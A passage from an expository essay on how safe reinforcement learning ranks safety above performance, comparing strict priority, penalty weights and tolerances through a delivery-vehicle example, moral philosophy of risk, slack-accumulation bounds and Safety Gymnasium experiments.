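No penalty weight λ reproduces strict priority in every environment, because on some road the more dangerous option could save more than λ minutes per unit of risk. More complicated formulas fail too. Suppose a single score could rank every combination of danger and travel time by strict priority. At each level of danger, a quick trip would score higher than a slow one, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of danger could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that lies in no other gap. But danger can take more values than there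 are fractions, so no such score exists.

The two-entry version gives all disasters the same pair, so a vehicle that cannot avoid a crash has no reason to prefer one that kills one person to one that kills five. When Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events, nothing the vehicle does after a disaster affects the ranking, even if it could still avoid a second impact. A designer can repair this by grading the first entry, for instance at −1 for each person killed.

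Strict priority is therefore coherent. But if a designer would accept some trade-off between danger and time, the theorem gives them no reason to stop. Shakerinava and colleagues' condition is that the objectives cannot be traded off, and it is far from obvious that collisions and delivery times meet it.

### When every action carries some danger

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate strict priority with a small map on which leaving certain places carries a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one starting point, the machine goes left because it is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the higher reward. Performance matters on this map because the designers made some of the probabilities exactly equal. On a real road, two actions almost never have exactly the same probability of causing a collision, so performance would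 almost never affect the choice.

Moral philosophers have studied the same problem in human conduct. *Duty and Doubt*, an article on moral reasoning under uncertainty, gives the example of someone who drives to the shops for chocolate and knowingly imposes a small risk of serious harm on the people they pass.

Martin Smith considers a similar case in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. Suppose that saving lives has strict priority over preventing headaches, and that driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. With expected deaths in the first entry and headaches in the second, the drive scores (−0.00000001, 0) and leaving the friend in pain scores (0, −1). The first entry decides, so the friend must go without painkillers, and the same would be true if a million friends had headaches. Many people who would never trade a life for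 any number of headaches would still make that drive.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), they ask how a theory that absolutely prohibits a kind of act should treat an act that might be of that kind. In their example, a skier is endangering several people's lives, possibly without meaning to, and the only way to save them is to kill the skier. They assume that an absolutist would forbid the killing if the skier meant no harm, and ask what the absolutist should do when nobody knows the skier's intentions.

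Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the question to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another, and finds three possible answers. If any chance of a violation counts, the theory forbids almost everything, since any action might break a promise that one has forgotten. If only violations that are certain count, the prohibition almost never applies, and a vehicle designer could ignore safety altogether because no policy is certain to cause a collision on a given trip. If violations count above some threshold probability, two acts can each be permissible whatever else one does, although doing both is forbidden because their combined risk exceeds the threshold. Huemer finds this paradoxical and recommends giving up absolute priority. A violation with probability p should instead have weight p × W, where W is the weight of a certain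 violation, which is how a penalty weight works.

The paradox depends on what the threshold measures. If a vehicle may have at most a 2-in-a-million chance of a collision per day, two trips at 1.2 in a million each are permissible separately but not together. If the limit is instead 2 collisions per million trips, the vehicle can make any number of such trips without exceeding it. Limiting the rate avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't limit how many people the fleet injures in total.

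### Attempts to rescue the ranking

Huemer considers several ways to avoid this problem, and they work no better for machines. One is to prohibit only intended harm, as the doctrine of double effect does. A delivery vehicle's collisions are side effects of driving, so this rule would permit all six policies in the original example, including E with its 8.0 collisions per million trips. Another is to count the risks someone has already taken. Huemer objects that one jury might then convict at 95% certainty of guilt, while another would need 99% because it had previously convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. Similarly, a vehicle that had taken risks in the morning would have to be more careful around pedestrians in the afternoon.

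A more attractive proposal is to limit the risk to each individual. Huemer imagines a limit of 10% and a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The limit forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, since each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A delivery company could exploit such a limit by spreading its dangerous trips over more streets, which would lower each resident's risk without preventing any injuries.

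In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Chad Lee-Stronach defends priority orderings against these arguments by proving that fixed limits cause the trouble. Under a fixed limit, an act's own risk settles whether it is permissible, regardless of the alternatives. Such a rule cannot permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and also reach the same verdict whether the acts are described singly or as a series. It also fails in forced choices. On the mountain road with policies at 3.0 and 4.0 collisions, a hard limit of 2.0 forbids both and gives no reason to prefer the safer one. A strict ranking passes all of Lee-Stronach's tests because it always permits the option with the least expected wrongdoing.

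This answers the charge that strict priority forbids everything, but it does not let performance influence the choice. Lee-Stronach accepts that the slightest prospect of doing right then takes priority over any certainty of doing good. His justification is that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong, so a benefit gained by torturing a child has little or no moral value. That is persuasive when a minute is saved by running someone over, but less so when it is saved on a trip that hurt nobody and carried an extra one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Most of the minutes a designer has to decide about are of the second kind.

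Lee-Stronach also describes a less strict alternative, in which the total value of lesser goods approaches a ceiling as they accumulate. Martin Smith's figures for such a scheme are −1 for one headache, −1½ for two, −1¾ for three, and −2 for a death. No number of headaches is then as bad as a death, yet the drive to the pharmacy is acceptable, because a tiny chance of −2 is better than a certain −1. But with these figures, a 50% chance of a death is no worse than one headache. If the designer instead sets a death at −1,000,000, any chance of death above 2 in a million is worse than any number of headaches. The designer still has to choose this figure, which determines how much danger a benefit can justify.

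Another approach is to ignore very small risks, which philosophers call *de minimis*. In *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), Lee-Stronach kept the strict ranking but, as Martin Smith explains, left outcomes below a threshold probability out of the calculation. If the threshold is 1 in 50 million, the fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy is left out and the friend gets the painkillers.

The result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Martin Smith's example is a huge pile of painkillers that contains ten poisoned pills. The chance of picking any particular poisoned pill may be below the threshold even though the chance of picking one of the ten is above it. If a vehicle has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and the threshold is one in ten million, the collision counts. But if the designer lists collisions on each of twenty equally dangerous streets as separate outcomes,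 each has a chance of one in twenty million, so none of them counts. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues more generally that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally.

Martin Smith's own solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need a special explanation, rather than improbable ones. A fatal accident on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need a special explanation, so the driver may ignore that possibility. Picking a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some would not need one, however finely one divides the pile. Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three objections to this theory, and Smith tries to answer them in his paper *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

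The theory may permit too much risk in vehicle design. A collision involving a well-maintained automated vehicle would usually need a special explanation, such as a failed sensor or a child running out from behind a van. If so, the company could ignore collisions under all six policies and use E, the fastest. To prevent this, it would need to set how abnormal a risk must be to count as negligible, and that threshold is another tolerance.

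### Differences too small to measure

Even a designer who accepts all the consequences of strict priority has to find out which policy is safer. Suppose the true rates of two policies are 1.0 and 1.1 serious collisions per million trips, and the company runs n million trips with each. If collisions occur independently, the variance of each count equals its expected value, so the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of √(2.1/n). For a difference of 0.1 to be significant at the 95% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard deviations. This gives

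n = 2.1 × (1.96 / 0.1)² = 2.1 × 19.6² ≈ 807,

or 807 million trips with each policy. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each making 20 trips a day, would take about 220 years to complete the trips for both policies. Even then, the company would have only about an even chance of getting a significant result. For an 80% chance, it would need about 1.65 billion trips with each policy.

Larger differences take far fewer trips:

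| Rates compared (collisions per million trips) | Trips needed with each policy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 2.0 | 11.5 million |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 38 million |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 211 million |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 807 million |

Simulation can supply trips much faster, but the company must then ask whether the simulator's collision rate is within 0.1 per million trips of the rate on the road. It can't find that out by running the same simulator for longer.

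A supporter of strict priority could have the machine rank policies by their estimated rates, whether or not the difference is significant. This rule is consistent, but its choices would often depend on chance. Suppose two policies both have a true rate of 1.0, and one takes 20 minutes while the other takes 30. After 10 million trips with each, the slower policy will have the better record about 45% of the time. The vehicle would then take ten minutes longer on every trip and be no safer. In practice, designers have to treat some differences as ties.

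### Allowing for error or permitting danger

A tolerance can therefore be used in two ways. It can allow for measurement error, so that the machine does not give up performance for a difference in safety that may not exist. It can also permit extra danger that the designer knows about, because the extra performance seems worth it. Critics who say that rankings hide a trade-off are right about the second use, where the tolerance implies how much danger the designer will accept in exchange for performance. Their objection is much weaker against the first, although someone must still decide which policy to use when the evidence is unclear.

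An auditor cannot tell from the size of a slack whether it allows for error or permits a less safe policy, but she can check whether it changes as evidence accumulates. An allowance for error should halve when the amount of data quadruples. With fewer than 11.5 million trips per policy, a company could defend a slack of 1.0 because it cannot reliably tell rates of 1.0 and 2.0 apart. With 100 million trips per policy, the margin of error in that comparison is only about 0.34, so if the company still uses a slack of 1.0, most of it is permission to choose a less safe policy.

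Engineers can run a more direct test in a simulator. They can build a simple environment in which they know the exact risk of every action, and give those figures to the vehicle's software. A tolerance that only allows for error in the risk estimates should then fall to zero. If the vehicle still chooses a faster but more dangerous action, its tolerance permits known danger.

The auditor should also combine results from many roads. Faster policies tend to be more dangerous, so a company that always picks the faster of two policies that appear equally safe will tend to add danger, even if it sets its tolerance honestly. The difference may be undetectable on any one road, but if the company has 11.5 million trips with each policy on each of 70 roads, the combined record can reveal an average difference of 0.1.

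The burden of proof also matters. If policies count as equally safe until someone proves otherwise, a company with little data can treat nearly all of them as equal, and it has a reason not to collect more. A regulator could instead require the company to show that the faster policy is at most a stated margin more dangerous than the safest one. With a margin of zero, a faster policy that was exactly as safe would pass this test only about one time in forty at the usual 95% level. The regulator would therefore have to choose a positive margin and publish it as the extra danger that the company may impose.

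### Cycles and unused options

Treating small differences as ties creates a logical problem. For example, the machine might compare three policies in pairs, applying a slack of 0.5 each time.

| Policy | Collisions per million trips | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.0 | 30 |
| Medium | 1.4 | 25 |
| Fast | 1.8 | 20 |

Slow and medium differ by 0.4, so they tie on safety and medium wins on time. Medium and fast also differ by 0.4, so fast wins on time. But fast and slow differ by 0.8, which exceeds the slack, so slow wins on safety. Each policy loses to one of the others, so none is best.

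The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. Some people chose the larger prize when the chances differed only a little, but the better chance when they differed a lot, so their choices formed a cycle.

The cycle can make a program's choice depend on the order in which the policies are listed. Suppose the program keeps the best policy found so far and compares it with the next one. It ends with fast if the list runs slow, medium, fast, but with slow if the list runs medium, fast, slow. Reordering the list could therefore change the vehicle's collision rate from 1.8 to 1.0, even if the ranking and the slack stayed the same.

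Measuring the slack from the safest policy removes the cycle. The limit is then 1.5, and the vehicle uses the medium policy. But the choice depends on policies that the vehicle never uses, as it did when better brakes added a seventh policy to the delivery vehicle's list. If an engineer adds a very cautious policy with a rate of 0.5 and a travel time of 60 minutes, the limit falls to 1.0 and the vehicle uses the slow policy. A company could exploit this by leaving very cautious policies off the list to raise the limit. An auditor would therefore need to know both the slack and which policies the company considered.

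A penalty weight, a fixed threshold and strict priority all avoid both problems, because each compares two policies regardless of what else is available and never produces a cycle. Of the three, only strict priority has no number to set. A slack also differs from an absolute prohibition as Jackson and Smith define it. In a passage that Lee-Stronach quotes, they say that what makes an act absolutely prohibited must not depend on the available alternatives. Under a slack, the medium policy can go from acceptable to unacceptable when the alternatives change, even though it is as dangerous as before.

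## Bounds on accumulation: small tolerances over many decisions

At each decision, a per-step tolerance, η, lets the delivery vehicle take any action whose safety score is within η of the best available. The designer sets only η, but the danger this adds to a trip also depends on how many decisions the vehicle makes and how often a riskier action is faster.

### How the losses add up

An action's value is the expected total score if the machine takes the action now and then acts as well as possible for the rest of the run. Programs usually discount future scores using a number γ slightly below 1. They multiply a score that arrives one decision later by γ, a score that arrives two decisions later by γ², and so on.

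Wray and colleagues worked out how much a per-step tolerance can cost. Suppose the machine always takes an action whose value is η below the best. At the first decision it loses η, on the assumption that it will behave perfectly from then on. But at the second decision it gives up η again, which counts as γη from the start of the run, and at the third it gives up another η, which counts as γ²η. The total loss is at most

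η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the loss over the whole run can be 100 times the per-step tolerance η. To guarantee a total slack of δ, the designer must set η = (1 − γ)δ, so a total slack of 1 requires a per-step tolerance of 0.01. The related paper *Multiobjective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* derives bounds on slack for machines that can observe only part of their situation.

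Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result (Proposition 1) for programs that learn by trial and error. With a tolerance of τ on each action, the trained policy scores at most τ/(1 − γ) lower on the top objective than a strictly ranked policy. The same limit applies to the second objective, but the proposition does not cover a third.

Their Theorem 1 gives a stronger guarantee. The program will learn a strictly ranked policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions in any state. They presumably mean actions that are not exactly tied, since no positive tolerance is smaller than a gap of zero. A tolerance that small permits no known danger and only allows for errors in the estimates while the program learns. However, Skalse and colleagues call the condition "quite strong" and admit that the designer cannot generally know the limit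 beforehand. For example, braking now and braking a tenth of a second later may differ in collision risk by less than one in a billion, and the tolerance would have to be smaller than that difference.

### Twelve thousand decisions

Suppose the delivery vehicle makes ten decisions a second, or 12,000 in a 20-minute trip. If it is allowed to add a one-in-a-billion collision risk at each decision, the total added risk is at most 12,000 in a billion, or 12 extra collisions per million trips. That is six times policy C's total of 2.0.

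This calculation leaves out the discount because a collision at the end of the trip hurts people as much as one at the start. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a collision a minute ahead about 0.25% as much. A guarantee about the discounted score therefore does little to limit the number of collisions on a 20-minute trip.

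| Risk allowed at each decision | Extra collisions per million trips if all 12,000 decisions use it | If only 100 decisions use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 12,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 120 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 12 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 12 billion | 1 | 0.008 |

The worst case occurs only if every decision offers a faster action that uses the whole tolerance. Few decisions on an empty road would, so the last column may be closer to the real figure. An outsider who knows η can calculate the worst case in the middle column, but would need to know the roads to estimate how far below it the real figure is. If a software update makes the vehicle decide 20 times a second instead of 10, and η stays the same, the worst case doubles.

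A per-step tolerance can also add danger for very little benefit. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) build the tolerance into a single score. An action outside the tolerance scores minus infinity, while an action inside it gets no deduction, so the vehicle will accept any danger within the tolerance to save a millisecond. If each of the 12,000 decisions saved one millisecond, the trip would be 12 seconds shorter. Over a million trips, the company would save about 3,300 hours of driving and cause 12 collisions, which is about 280 hours saved per collision. The whole-trip slack that selected policy C implied that avoiding one collision was worth at least 25,000 hours.

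### Why designers loosen the safe setting

A designer who wants to guarantee at most one extra collision per million trips has to set η at one in 12 billion. This would rule out many choices that the whole-trip slack permits. Suppose overtaking a tractor would save four minutes and add 0.5 collisions per million trips. A whole-trip slack of 1.0 allows this if the vehicle takes no other avoidable risks. The per-step tolerance forbids it, because the added risk is 6,000 times η. Even the looser setting of one in a billion forbids overtaking, although it could permit 12 extra collisions per million trips through small risks that add up over many decisions.

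The driving example from Wray and colleagues, which allows ten seconds of slack on travel time, has the same difficulty. If γ were 0.99, the safe tolerance at each junction would be a tenth of a second. Their model adds five seconds per junction, so the planner would have to reject a route that had one more junction but was otherwise just as quick.

Tercan and Prabhu conclude that slacks small enough for the guarantee are "generally too tight to allow user preferences". They report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein noticed this in 2015 and argued that a program that ignores the bound can still be useful, although it loses the guarantee. Wray and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case that users can relax. Relaxing the bound is reasonable when choosing roads by travel time, but if the slack is on collisions, the designer no longer has a proven limit on how much danger the vehicle may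 add and has to find out by testing.

Keeping to the safe setting also has a drawback. Miura and colleagues point out that per-step restrictions rule out too many actions, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In the tractor example, the vehicle would have to stay behind the tractor even if overtaking saved 40 minutes.

### Thresholded Q-learning and where it fails

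Q-learning is a standard way for a program to estimate action values. After each action, the program adjusts its estimate for that action towards the score it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed in 1998, keeps separate estimates for each objective. To choose an action, the program starts with the top objective and keeps every action that meets that objective's threshold, or only the best action if none does. It filters the remaining actions in the same way for each lower objective except the last, then picks the one that is best for the last objective.

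Applying a fixed threshold at every decision can be far more dangerous than applying a small slack. Suppose the delivery vehicle accepts any action that could still let it finish with at most 2.0 expected collisions per million trips. The safest policy has 1.0, so the first decision may add up to 1.0. If it does and no collision occurs, the next decision may add 1.0 again, because the program does not count danger that has already passed. As the remaining trip gets shorter and safer, the amount each decision may add grows towards 2.0. At worst, 12,000 decisions adding an average of 1.5 each would cause a collision on nearly one trip in 50.

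Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies chosen by fixed thresholds "can be arbitrarily bad", even when some policy meets the threshold everywhere. They also found thresholds hard to combine with neural networks. With a threshold of −0.2 and γ = 0.99, an estimation error of more than about 0.002 would add bias. They therefore replaced the threshold with a slack measured from the best action, which restores the η/(1 − γ) guarantee.

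Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning fails when the limited objective accumulates from step to step, as collision risk does. Tercan and Prabhu show that it also fails when the top objective is to reach a goal and the lower objective gives the machine no reason to finish.

In their example, a machine in a small maze starts two squares below the goal, with a bad square in between. Going straight takes two moves, and going round the bad square takes four. The top objective gives one point for reaching the goal, and the lower one penalises bad squares. People would want the machine to go round the bad square to reach the goal.

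A fixed threshold cannot produce this. The program caps each value at the threshold and then discounts it, so only the final move into the goal can reach the threshold. At every earlier square, all actions have values below the threshold, so the choice depends only on the top objective and the machine takes the short route over the bad square. Without discounting, all actions tie at the threshold, and the machine may never reach the goal.

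A slack fails for a different reason. With γ = 0.99, going straight is worth 0.99 at the start and going round is worth 0.970, so the slack must be at least 0.0197 to permit going round. When the machine is next to the goal, entering it is worth 1 and bumping into the wall first is worth 0.99, so the slack must be below 0.01 to make the machine enter. No slack meets both requirements. With a slack of 0.02, the machine may bump into the wall forever, because at each decision the value of bumping is calculated as if the machine will enter the goal on the next move.

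The η/(1 − γ) bound does not guarantee arrival here. For a slack of 0.02 it allows a loss of 2 points, and a machine that never arrives loses only 1. A slack below 0.01 would guarantee arrival but rule out the detour. Tercan and Prabhu show that a slack can guarantee arrival and still allow the detour only if γ is below about 0.62, which would make the machine very short-sighted.

A delivery vehicle whose lowest objective is travel time is less likely to get stuck in this way, since every wasted move makes the trip longer. But Tercan and Prabhu describe another failure that can occur even when the lower objective rewards finishing. In a longer maze, four rows contain bad squares, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4. Going round any of them takes two extra moves. One sensible policy avoids the squares with a penalty of 5 and crosses the others, but no single threshold or slack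 produces it. With γ = 0.99, the slack must be at least 0.0197 to permit the detour in the last row, where the penalty is 5, but below 0.0193 to refuse the detour in the row before, where the penalty is 4. The two extra moves count for less in the earlier row only because it is further from the goal.

A penalty weight can easily produce this policy. If the designer counts moves without discounting and treats each penalty point as 0.45 moves, the machine takes the two-move detour around a square with a penalty of 5, which counts as 2.25 moves, but crosses a square with a penalty of 4, which counts as 1.8. Here the weight expresses what the designer wants better than the tolerance does, and it is easier to explain.

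Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the method by having the program estimate values from its actual behaviour instead of assuming it would behave perfectly later, but its policy then kept oscillating. They also tried giving the lowest objective a threshold too, to prevent sacrifices that achieve nothing. The results were highly sensitive to both thresholds, and Tercan and Prabhu concede that the extra threshold removes much of the method's intuitive appeal. They then turned to methods that adjust the policy as a whole.

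### What the units tell an outsider

Li and Czarnecki apply their slack to action values. In their simulated city, the safety score is roughly −1 at any moment when the car collides, or is less than three seconds from a collision and getting closer, and 0 otherwise. During training, an action was acceptable if its value was at most 0.2 below that of the safest action. They then adjusted this tolerance by hand before testing.

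The 0.2 could mean a 20% chance of a collision or a 20% chance of one dangerously close moment, and the guarantee is weak either way. A car in danger at every moment would score −1/(1 − γ) in total, and the slack permits a loss of 0.2/(1 − γ), a fifth of that. In the worst case, the guarantee would still hold for a car in danger at one moment in five, on roads where the safest policy would have kept it out of danger throughout.

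Discounting makes the unit even harder to interpret. At ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, an action that created a 50% chance of an unavoidable collision ten seconds later would lose about 0.18, which is within the slack of 0.2. To translate that slack into injuries, an outsider would need the scoring rule, the discount, the number of decisions per second and some evidence that the estimated values are accurate. Li and Czarnecki describe values learned by this kind of network as "empirically very inaccurate".

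Tercan and Prabhu report that a 2022 paper on urban driving by Zhang, Lin, Han and Lv puts the slack on action probabilities instead. One component of the paper's program gives each action a probability of being chosen. If it gives braking 0.5, holding speed 0.4 and swerving 0.1, a slack of 0.15 would admit braking and holding speed. These figures describe how often the program would choose each action, not how often the action hurts someone, though an outsider could easily mistake them for risks because they are probabilities.

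In some programs, including the type that Rietz and colleagues use, the two units have a known relation. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so an action whose value is 0.2 lower is 82% as likely as the better one. If the designer multiplies all the scores by ten, the same action becomes 14% as likely, although the road and the danger have not changed. A slack on values would at least grow by a known factor when the scores do. Action values are the more informative unit, but neither unit gives a regulator a collision rate.

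### Limiting the whole trip

Supporters of tolerances can reply that accumulation is a fault of the per-step method, not of rankings. Miura and colleagues define the slack on the expected total from the starting point, so all 12,000 small losses together must fit within it. The policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues also applies its tolerance to the policy's overall score. This reply correctly answers the mathematical objection, but a whole-trip limit is much harder to enforce.

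The older method for solving the series of constrained problems computes over every possible state, although Miura and colleagues found a search method that skips many irrelevant ones. In *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022) say that exact solutions are not feasible in practice because every objective depends on the current policy. They define a slack on the whole run and then replace it with a local slack at each state. Rietz and colleagues make the same substitution and use the same symbol, ε, for both tolerances. An auditor who finds a value for ε in a company's documents should therefore ask which tolerance the code applies, since the two can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

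A whole-trip limit applies to an average over all trips, so it also lets the vehicle take large risks in rare situations, which a small per-step tolerance would forbid. Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in 100,000. If the vehicle accepted an extra 10% chance of hitting the child to avoid braking, this would add one collision per million trips, which is within a slack of 1.0. A per-step tolerance of one in a billion would make the vehicle brake. The guarantee that Wray and colleagues proved in 2015 also holds from every state, including the moment when the child appears, while the whole-trip limit holds only from the depot. A careful designer might therefore want both limits, but would then have to justify two numbers.

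The vehicle could also keep a running total of the risk it has already accepted. Tercan and Prabhu suggest, as a direction for research, adding such a record to the machine's description of its state. The program would then have to learn what to do in each situation for every possible total. Huemer's objection to counting the risks someone has already taken would also apply.

Even an exact whole-trip limit depends on what counts as a trip. If a delivery round has ten stops and the company treats each leg as a separate trip, the round gets the slack ten times instead of once. A limit per hour or per kilometre of driving would prevent this.

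## Controlled experiments: what happens when the tolerance or the weight is changed

In theory, loosening a limit on danger and lowering the weight on danger move a machine along the same curve of possible policies. Researchers can test this in simulation by training the same robot many times, changing only the limit or the weight between runs, and recording performance and danger each time. The results do not fully match the theory, since some robots exceed the limit their designers set and others become more dangerous without performing any better.

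Many of these experiments use Safety Gymnasium, a public set of simulated tasks. In the navigation tasks, a small robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push objects while avoiding certain areas and objects. In the velocity tasks, a legged robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. The simulator awards points for performance, which add up to the return, and counts unsafe contact or speeding as cost. This cost doesn't measure injuries, and no formula converts a cost of 25 into a number of collisions per million trips.

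### Changing the weight

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report 2,480 training runs on eight of these tasks. For each task, they trained ten robots from different random starting points at each of 25 fixed values of the penalty weight λ between 0.1 and 10. They also rescaled the program's updates so that safety and performance had equal influence at a weight of 1 on every task.

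The weight needed to bring the cost down to a given limit varied from task to task, even after this rescaling, which should have made weights easier to compare. Within a task, the average results changed fairly smoothly with the weight. A higher weight lowered both the cost and the return, except on two tasks, where the return rose slightly over short ranges of the weight. Spoor and colleagues think these rises may come from the way they smoothed noisy data.

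The averages hide large differences between runs. On HalfCheetah, a running task, Spoor and colleagues' best weight for a cost limit of 400 gave an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation was 428. Since a cost cannot be negative, some results must have been more than twice the limit. A designer who trained a single robot with this weight might get one far more dangerous than the average.

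Yang and colleagues, who designed LexiSafe, tried four weights in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Their program learned only from recorded driving and had to keep both crashes and speed within set limits. They gave speed a weight of 1 and crashes a weight of 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. None of these produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the crash weight did not reliably reduce violations. The ranked version of the program stayed within both limits and still earned a high return.

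A crash weight of 5,000 should have made the car extremely cautious. If it kept crashing, the program had probably misjudged which actions cause crashes, which would make the result weaker evidence against weights. The experiment also changed several things at once. The ranked program learned a separate estimate for each cost and adjusted its multipliers during training, while the weighted program combined everything into one score with fixed weights. It would have been fairer to compare the ranked program with an ordinary constrained method that used the same separate estimates.

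Yang and colleagues also reversed the ranking, putting speed above crashes. The program then reduced the speed cost first, but it still ended with both costs within their limits, as before. This fits Tercan and Prabhu's observation that the order of priority doesn't matter when a machine can meet all its thresholds at once. Because the program could meet both limits, the test could not show what the ranking does when avoiding a crash conflicts with a lower rule.

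Researchers who need a single fixed weight sometimes use a priority ordering to choose it. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a range of weights in each environment. Among the weights up to a cap, it keeps those whose return is no more than two standard errors below the return with no penalty, then picks the one with the fewest safety violations. This rule is a priority ordering with a tolerance, but it puts performance first and safety second. If a company published only the resulting weight, outsiders could not tell that performance had come first.

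### Changing the limit

Spoor and colleagues also trained robots to stay under a cost limit, with a program that adjusts λ during training as LexiSafe does. They used two limits on each task. These are the average results for the simplest version of the program, which moves λ in proportion to the gap between the cost and the limit:

| Task | Tighter and looser limit | Return under each | Measured cost under each |
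|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 and 41.8 | 9.6 and 19.9 |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 and 22.8 | 9.1 and 25.5 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 0.5 and 5.6 | 7.8 and 26.7 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 0.6 and 4.4 | 8.9 and 25.4 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 and 1,683 | 24.5 and 358 |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 3,128 and 3,400 | 22.6 and 382 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,746 and 2,940 | 22.3 and 315 |
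| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,387 and 2,727 | 27.8 and 323 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled the return on Goal but did not increase it on Circle. On Hopper, the cost rose almost fifteenfold while the return stayed the same, and on Ant the return fell. The cost rose with the limit on all eight tasks, even where the return did not. This is probably because the program lowers λ once the cost is below the limit, which gives the robot less and less incentive to avoid danger that doesn't increase its return.

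Better policies did exist. With a fixed weight chosen for each limit, the return on Walker2d rose from 2,669 to 4,334, although the average cost of 410 slightly exceeded the looser limit. The trade-off implied by a tolerance is therefore the one a perfectly trained machine would make. A real machine may accept all the extra danger and gain much less performance than that trade-off implies.

The robots did not always stay within the limit either. Under the simple program, the average cost was too high in four of the 16 combinations of task and limit. Spoor and colleagues also tested PID control, a more elaborate way of adjusting λ. Its average cost was too high in seven combinations, as was the average cost with the weights chosen from the sweep. The worst navigation result came from PID control on Goal, where the limit was 10 and the measured cost was 27.5. That robot's return was more than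 three times that of the robot that kept to the limit. A manufacturer that published only the limit of 10 would misdescribe how the robot behaved.

In some tasks, changing the limit has much less effect on performance. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) tested limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 on a simulated car joining a motorway. The average cost was highly sensitive to the limit, and loose limits sometimes made training unstable, but the return hardly changed. The paper concludes that designers can tune the limit for safety without affecting performance. This also means that there was little trade-off to hide within that range. Cost and return were both best at 0.01, not at the tightest limit, which slowed training.

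A limit of zero can make training fail. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, from the 25 used in earlier work to 0. Methods that adjust a multiplier then did much worse and could not reach a reasonable return, because their training became unstable. This is consistent with the theory, in which the weight that matches a limit can grow without bound as the slack approaches zero.

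A tolerance takes much less work to set than a weight if the designer already knows how much danger she will accept. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs on each task to sweep the weight, while a program that adjusts λ needed ten runs for each limit, and the simple version met the limit more often. If the designer doesn't know how much danger to accept, she first has to find out how much performance each level of danger allows. Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two limits for each task, including 5 and 400 on every velocity task, and they chose these limits from the curves in their weight sweep.

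### Sudden changes and further settings

A program that enforces a limit can change its behaviour abruptly near that limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why. Suppose the policy stays the same for a moment and has an average cost of c, under a limit of d. The program looks for the λ that minimises

λ × (d − c).

The best penalty weight λ is zero when the cost c is below the limit d, and the largest allowed value when c is even slightly above d. With a limit of 25, the best λ is therefore zero at a cost of 24.9 and the maximum at 25.1. This switch occurs even when the cost is known exactly. If cost estimates arrive late, the penalty may also lag behind changes in the policy. The paper adds a squared term to the formula so that λ rises continuously.

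Most programs avoid the full jump by moving λ in small steps, but this can cause swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) found that λ and the cost rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart. The robot would break the limit, become cautious as the penalty grew, and then drift back as the penalty faded. PID control, which engineers have long used in machinery, damps these swings by responding to the current excess, the accumulated excess and how fast the cost is rising. The paper reports that this improved safety and made the program less sensitive to its settings.

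Later papers are more critical of PID control. *CSPO* (2026) notes that it adds settings to tune. *LOCU* (2026) tried a range of values for the three PID settings and still describes sensitivity as a challenge. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) says that designers have to retune PID and simpler methods for each environment. It proposes another controller that should stay stable without manual tuning, and compares it with the older ones over five random starting points. The 2020 paper made a similar claim for PID, so independent tests of the new controller would be useful.

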